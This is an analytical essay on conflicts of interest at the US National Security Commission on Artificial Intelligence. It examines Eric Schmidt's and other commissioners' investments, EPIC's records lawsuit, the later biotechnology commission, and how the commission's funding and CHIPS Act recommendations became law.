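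The closest thing to an answer came in July 2023, in the separate dispute over the Office of Strategic Capital, which encourages private investment in technologies the military wants. The office had taken on two part-time advisers who also worked for a defence consultancy and a venture capital firm. Heidi Shyu, the Pentagon official responsible, told Warren that the two advised on research and internal policies and took no part in matters affecting the finances of outside organisations. They therefore needed no waivers and did not have to sell anything. Warren (2023) replied in September that people who help write selection criteria can affect which companies receive money. She also noted that the advisers' disclosure forms were not public. Shyu's reasoning would cover nearly all of the commission's work, though she was not writing about it.

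In the same letter, Warren quoted a remark by Schmidt that Bloomberg had reported. Schmidt told an audience on Capitol Hill that commission staff who later joined the government "are your emissaries", and compared this to placing your own person in a company that you hope will buy from you. Warren took the remark as a description of influence-peddling. Schmidt may only have meant that former staff help to get a commission's ideas adopted, which is an ordinary aim for any advisory body, but the sales comparison was unfortunate given his many investments in the field.

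Warren's proposed remedy, the Anti-Corruption and Public Integrity Act, would make agencies publish ethics information about advisory committee members, including the matters they had withdrawn from. It would also apply the full ethics rules to special government employees who serve more than 60 days, and require most of them to stay out of matters likely to benefit an employer or client from the previous four years. Publishing the withdrawals seems the most useful measure for a body like the commission. A strict rule on employers might have kept the heads of Oracle and of Amazon's cloud business out of much of its work, which would have defeated the purpose of appointing them.

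### What EPIC's lawsuit opened up

EPIC's lawsuit gave the public far more access to the commission than the commission had offered, but it did not give access to the members' finances. In the first ruling, Judge Trevor McFadden held that the Freedom of Information Act applied to the commission because of how Congress had described it. The act covers any "establishment in the executive branch", and Congress had used those terms when it created the commission.

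The government next argued that a body covered by that law could not also be subject to the open-meetings rules for advisory committees. McFadden disagreed in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), decided in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. He compared the commission to Janus, the Roman god whose two faces look backward and forward, because one law applied to its old records and the other to its future meetings. But he dismissed EPIC's claims under a third law, on administrative procedure, because the commission could only give advice, not make binding decisions. The two sides settled in July 2021, according to EPIC (2021).

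The commission released its records in 14 batches between January 2020 and February 2021, including emails from Schmidt, Catz, Horvitz, Jassy and Moore. The correspondence of Schmidt and Work (2019) includes a July staff update that lists the members of each working group. Schmidt, Moore of Google and Horvitz of Microsoft were the only members of the group on AI research. Catz of Oracle and Jassy of Amazon Web Services were two of the five members of the group on national security applications, whose staff were then consulting defence and intelligence organisations.

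Assigning members by expertise made sense, but it also put executives to work on the subjects closest to their companies' business. Recusals would have mattered most in those groups' meetings. The update doesn't mention any, and the government blacked out much of the update's account of the groups' discussions.

The November 2020 batch showed that Schmidt had filed a 38-page ethics disclosure form, according to EPIC's page about the case. The form itself stayed confidential, so after two court victories and more than a year of releases, the public still did not know which interests he had listed.

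### The biotechnology commission

Schmidt's next appointment is a good test of whether anything changed. Soon after the AI commission closed, he joined the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created in the defence act for fiscal year 2022. Its instructions closely follow the AI commission's, but Congress added the word "investments". According to U.S. Congress' *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2023), the new commission was to consider the "methods, means, and investments necessary to advance and secure" American biotechnology.

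Schmidt again had money in the field. Becker's Hospital Review's *Former Google CEO to serve on federal biotech commission*, citing CNBC, said that he held stakes in several biotechnology companies through the venture capital firm First Spark Ventures and would not have to sell them. CNBC's investigation and Warren's first letter were already public by then, so the people responsible for the new commission almost certainly knew about the issue.

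The founding law addresses conflicts of interest only in a clause about gifts to the commission. It requires members to follow the ethics rules for congressional employees but does not itself require them to publish their holdings. The law did not fix the disclosure problem that Schmidt's critics had complained about.

The biotechnology commission is probably less open than the AI commission was. Congress placed it in the legislative branch, where the Freedom of Information Act does not apply. EPIC won its first ruling because the AI commission was in the executive branch, so the same argument would fail here. The law also calls the new body a "legislative advisory committee", which probably exempts it from the open-meetings rules that EPIC used to win its second ruling. Congress may have had an innocent reason for the change. Four of the 11 commissioners listed in the National Security Commission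 on Emerging Biotechnology's *About the Commissioners* were serving members of Congress, and a legislative body is a natural place for them.

Jason Kelly, the biotechnology commission's first chair and the chief executive of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, attracted more concern than Schmidt. John Pelissero, a government ethics scholar, suggested in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Ginkgo Chief Jason Kelly is Chairing a Federal Biotech Advisory Group* that advising only Congress might limit the problem, because legislation is slow and Congress may not listen. His point about how directly advice becomes policy is reasonable, but the law also required the commission to report to the president, and Congress had already put some of the AI commission's proposals into law within two years.

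Senator Todd Young replaced Kelly as chair in September 2024. In the announcement, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *NSCEB Selects Sen. Young as Chair* (2024), the heads of the two armed services committees thanked Kelly and called companies like Ginkgo "integral" to the government's work on biotechnology. Schmidt stayed on as a member, and the commission published its final report under Young in April 2025.

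## How far the commission's advice served its members' interests

No published draft, email or minute shows a commissioner changing a recommendation to suit an investment. The evidence on whether private interests shaped the advice is circumstantial on both sides. Some recommendations in the final report would have helped the members' companies much more directly than others.

### Who stood to gain

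The commission's biggest request was for research outside the military. NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* proposed $2 billion for fiscal year 2022, doubling every year to reach $32 billion in 2026. With the $8 billion a year for defence research, that makes the $40 billion that Schmidt and Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, called "a modest down payment on future breakthroughs". They expected "hundreds of billions in federal spending" to follow.

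The commission wanted the $32 billion to go to federal science agencies such as the National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy and NASA, which pass much of their research money to universities and laboratories. The members with the most direct interest were therefore those from universities, research institutes and the NASA laboratory, whom critics seldom mention. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle would have gained indirectly, because AI researchers rent a lot of computing power and all four companies sell it. The letter also called for "shared cloud computing access", which could have led to a large contract for one of them.

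The defence money was more closely tied to Schmidt's own holdings, which included a stake in the Pentagon contractor Duality Technologies through his venture capital firm. Faster military purchasing would have helped him too. At the hearing recorded in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Elise Stefanik, the senior Republican on one of the subcommittees, said the commission's report underscored the need to cut red tape between the Pentagon and private companies. A start-up is more likely than a large contractor to run out of money while waiting years for a decision. Schmidt sat on the board of one such start-up, Rebellion Defense, and the commissioners Chris Darby and Gilman Louie worked for firms that invest in young technology companies.

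Schmidt also had a reason to want this that was independent of his portfolio. Northrop reported that he toured more than 100 military bases as chairman of the Defense Innovation Board and was troubled to find staff at an air base in Qatar scheduling refuelling flights on whiteboards.

The commission's position on partnership with industry was less convenient for the largest companies represented on it than one might expect. Schmidt and Work wrote in their letter that the government "must partner with U.S. companies", but they also worried that only a few big companies and powerful states would be able to make the biggest breakthroughs. According to VentureBeat's article on the final report, the commission treated the consolidation of the AI industry as a threat to American competitiveness. Executives from four of the biggest companies put their names to that assessment. However, the letter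 proposed public investment and shared computing, which cloud companies could accept far more easily than antitrust action.

### The two abstentions

VentureBeat reported that Andrew Moore of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft abstained from chapters 2 and 11 of the final report because of perceived conflicts of interest. Chapter 11 contains the $32 billion recommendation. Horvitz told Defense One (2021) that he had wanted to avoid a conflict or the appearance of one, and pointed out that the commission had consulted academics and civil society organisations.

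The abstentions were proper, but they may have come rather late, because abstaining from the final vote does little about a conflict if the person has already helped to write the proposal. Moore, Horvitz and Schmidt made up the whole working group on AI research in July 2019, and Schmidt still owned about $5.3 billion of Alphabet shares in 2022. By early 2020 the commission was recommending that the government double its non-defence research on AI. NSCAI's *Third Quarter Recommendations* lists this proposal under the commission's work on research. If the group's membership had not changed by then, every commissioner in it had a tie to Google or Microsoft.

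This is probably the most suggestive evidence on the critics' side, though it would be stronger if the proposal had been unusual. Fortune (2020) reported that the White House had announced in February 2020 that it would raise spending on non-military AI research to $2 billion a year by 2022, the same sum with which the commission's plan begins. The commission added four further doublings.

VentureBeat did not report any abstention by Schmidt. At the meeting where the commission approved the report, he said the country needed "more money, more talent, stronger leadership", and Andy Jassy of Amazon spoke of "meaningful urgency to get moving".

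### From recommendation to law

The effect of any bias in the commission's advice depended on whether Congress acted on it, and Schmidt worked to ensure that it did. He described the approach at a May 2023 event held by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, and transcribed in FDD's *Thinking Forward After the NSCAI and CSC* (2023). A friend who had written a doctorate on commissions had told him that most fail because people admire the report but do nothing. The commission therefore drafted legislation for Congress and tried to get it into the annual defence act. Schmidt called this "pretty arrogant on our part" and said that "something like two-thirds" of the text had become law that way.

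Other counts also suggest unusual success. James Langevin, who chaired a House subcommittee, said the commission's first recommendations had produced 13 provisions in the defence act for fiscal year 2021. Northrop put the total at 54 pieces of legislation by June 2022. The commission planned to spend its last months getting specific proposals into the next defence act, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*.

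These counts don't measure who benefited, because a clause about training counts the same as one worth billions. Most of the 13 provisions concerned the government's AI workforce. It is hard to see how those would have enriched a technology company, and a government with more of its own engineers might need fewer contractors.

Congress did not follow the advice on research spending. The commission wanted $16 billion for non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025, but the government spent about $3.3 billion, according to CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*. Private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The AI research law that Congress passed around the end of the commission's second year was also modest. Under it, the Department of Energy's share would rise from $200 million to $262 million by 2025, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported. A bipartisan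 Senate working group later revived the commission's spending target, proposing at least $32 billion a year for "AI innovation", according to *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*.

If the commissioners hoped to profit from the research budget, they mostly failed. This limits how much the public could have lost, though it doesn't show what their motives were.

### Schmidt and the CHIPS Act

The commission got much more of what it wanted on semiconductors. Schmidt and Work had asked for federal investment and incentives of "perhaps $35 billion" to revive American chip manufacturing. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies and a 25 per cent tax credit, according to ITIF's *Extend the Semiconductor Sector Investment Credit* (2024). Congress raised the credit to 35 per cent in July 2025. The much larger total often quoted for the Act, about $280 billion,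 is the amount authorised. Only $52.7 billion was appropriated, according to The Washington Times' *CHIPS Act*, and authorised money can't be spent until Congress appropriates it.

Poulson wrote that Schmidt had claimed credit for the CHIPS Act, which is reasonably accurate. Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* reports that Schmidt told Nikkei Asia in July 2021 that the commission "played a big role" in getting an earlier version through the Senate. He was claiming credit for the commission's part in that stage, and the bill took another year to pass.

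The Tech Transparency Project thinks Schmidt played a larger part. It traces the Act to a $100 billion research plan that Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, announced in 2019 after he "received input" from Schmidt. Schumer and Representative Ro Khanna introduced the plan as the Endless Frontier Act in 2020, without success. They introduced it again in April 2021, a week after Schmidt and a group of former security officials urged President Biden to support it. Senator Michael Bennet said his amendments to the wider Senate bill drew on the commission's recommendations. Schmidt and his wife had also given Schumer and Khanna the maximum allowed in three of the previous four election cycles, and Schmidt had given more than $3 million to a political committee affiliated with Schumer.

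According to the Tech Transparency Project, Schmidt could benefit through several holdings. His family foundation owned shares in chip companies including TSMC, Micron and Nvidia, and his investment firm Tomorrow Ventures held nearly a million shares in another, Navitas. Less than three weeks after Biden signed the CHIPS Act, a company that Schmidt chaired joined a $4 million funding round for a semiconductor start-up. Some of these links are weak. The tax credit was for companies that build chip factories, so it did not directly help Nvidia, which designs chips but does not make them. Any gain on the foundation's shares would belong to the foundation, not to Schmidt. The Tech Transparency Project did not estimate how much he stood to make, and his spokesperson said he had complied with all disclosure requirements.

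Schmidt is easier to fault for what he left out in public. In July 2022 he wrote to the Wall Street Journal, which had called the bill a "corporate welfare vehicle", to argue that the legislation was vital. He did not mention his investments, which he could have disclosed in one sentence so that readers could judge for themselves.

The dates are more awkward for Louie because he was still on the commission when he discussed America's Frontier Fund with Chris McGuire, a White House science official who had previously worked for the commission. Emails obtained by the Tech Transparency Project show that they discussed it in July and August 2021. The fund hoped to manage government money for new technology, and the commission was pressing the government to spend more on it. A spokesperson for the fund replied that its founders had consulted a number of experts before setting it up. The fund also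 said it had not applied for or received any CHIPS Act money and did not lobby for the law, although it paid a law firm at least $140,000 for lobbying in 2022.

Schmidt's influence on the chip subsidies is easy to exaggerate. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, traces the chip programmes to the defence act for fiscal year 2021, which Congress passed before the commission finished its report. GAO (2026) describes the 2022 law as adding powers and money. According to an opinion article reposted by the speakers' agency WWSG, Trump administration officials were already persuading TSMC to build a factory in the United States in 2020, while lawmakers from both parties began the talks that led to the Act. By the time the commission's final report came out, Biden had pledged support for $32 billion to deal with the chip shortage, according to VentureBeat.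 Schmidt energetically supported the bill, but it would have had powerful backers without him. The Tech Transparency Project's account therefore fits the research half of the law better than the subsidies.

### Whether other advisers would have agreed

The commission called for $32 billion in AI funding by 2026, more than two other bodies recommended at about the same time, though the comparison is rough. In 2020 the president's council of science advisers wanted federal AI funding to reach $10 billion by 2030, according to VentureBeat's *White House advisory council calls on U.S. to increase AI funding*. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, wanted $25 billion a year by 2025, which was not drastically lower than the commission's figure. That similarity is less reassuring because Robert Work, the commission's vice chair, had once run the think tank.

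Concern about China was also widespread. At the March 2021 hearing, Stefanik, a Republican, and Stephen Lynch, a Democrat, both warned that China could overtake the United States in AI. They were partly repeating the report in front of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence of widespread concern than it seems. But Lynch also cited China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, which was independent of Schmidt. In 2020, however, Fortune had noted Schmidt's AI investments and suggested that he and politicians were stoking fears of China to create urgency about funding.

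Supporters credit the commission with getting Washington's attention. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, called its work "probably the most important commission report since the 9/11 Commission", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, Experts, Industry Highlight Need for Ethics After Defense Commission Releases Final AI Report* (2021). She later joined the board of America's Frontier Fund. Glenn Gerstell, formerly the National Security Agency's top lawyer, told Northrop that the report would not be ignored, partly "because of who wrote it". If he was right, the advice owed much of its influence to the same well-known members who had conflicts of interest.

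The unanimous final vote, which Datanami (2021) reported, is a good argument against a plot by the executives, because the academics and the NASA scientist had no company to promote. It is a weaker argument against bias, because research institutions also wanted research money and all fifteen members had agreed to serve on a body charged with advancing AI. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, interviewed in Tech Policy Press' *AI and National Security*, questioned the premises that AI is essential to American power and that military dominance makes the country safer. People who accept those premises will recommend spending more on AI whether or not they own shares in AI companies. That shared outlook is enough to explain the report's general direction, but money could still have influenced narrower choices, such as how fast the budget should grow or whether to recommend antitrust action.

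### The records that could settle it

Drafts are the most promising place to look for that kind of influence. In its *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), NSCAI generally expected to fund its defence proposals by moving money within the existing budget, and asked for new money only for civilian proposals. A year later it asked for $8 billion a year for defence research and the series of doublings that ended at $32 billion. The quarterly memorandums and an NSCAI draft from January 2021 are public, so a researcher could work out roughly when the requests grew. Finding out who asked for the increases is harder, because the government blacked out much of the working groups' discussions.

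The commission's votes may offer a little evidence of whether its advice served its members' interests. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *US Commission Sidesteps American Values in Recommendations on AI* reports that the commission once adopted "almost all" of a batch of 80 recommendations. The few it did not adopt would be worth studying, particularly if members with a commercial stake objected to them. The final vote was unanimous, so there is no dissenting opinion to examine.

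First-hand accounts of the commission's meetings would be better evidence, and one exists for Schmidt's earlier post at the Defense Innovation Board. Roma Laster, the Pentagon official who monitored conflicts of interest there, complained that Schmidt had asked a briefer which cloud provider a project used. When the briefer said Amazon, Schmidt reportedly asked whether they had considered another. Laster worried that he was hinting at Google. Northrop, who retold ProPublica's account of the incident, found no evidence that Google received preferential treatment because of Schmidt. Schmidt declined to comment. The commission's staff could say whether anything similar happened at the commission, but about a dozen of them went on to work for Schmidt's think tank.
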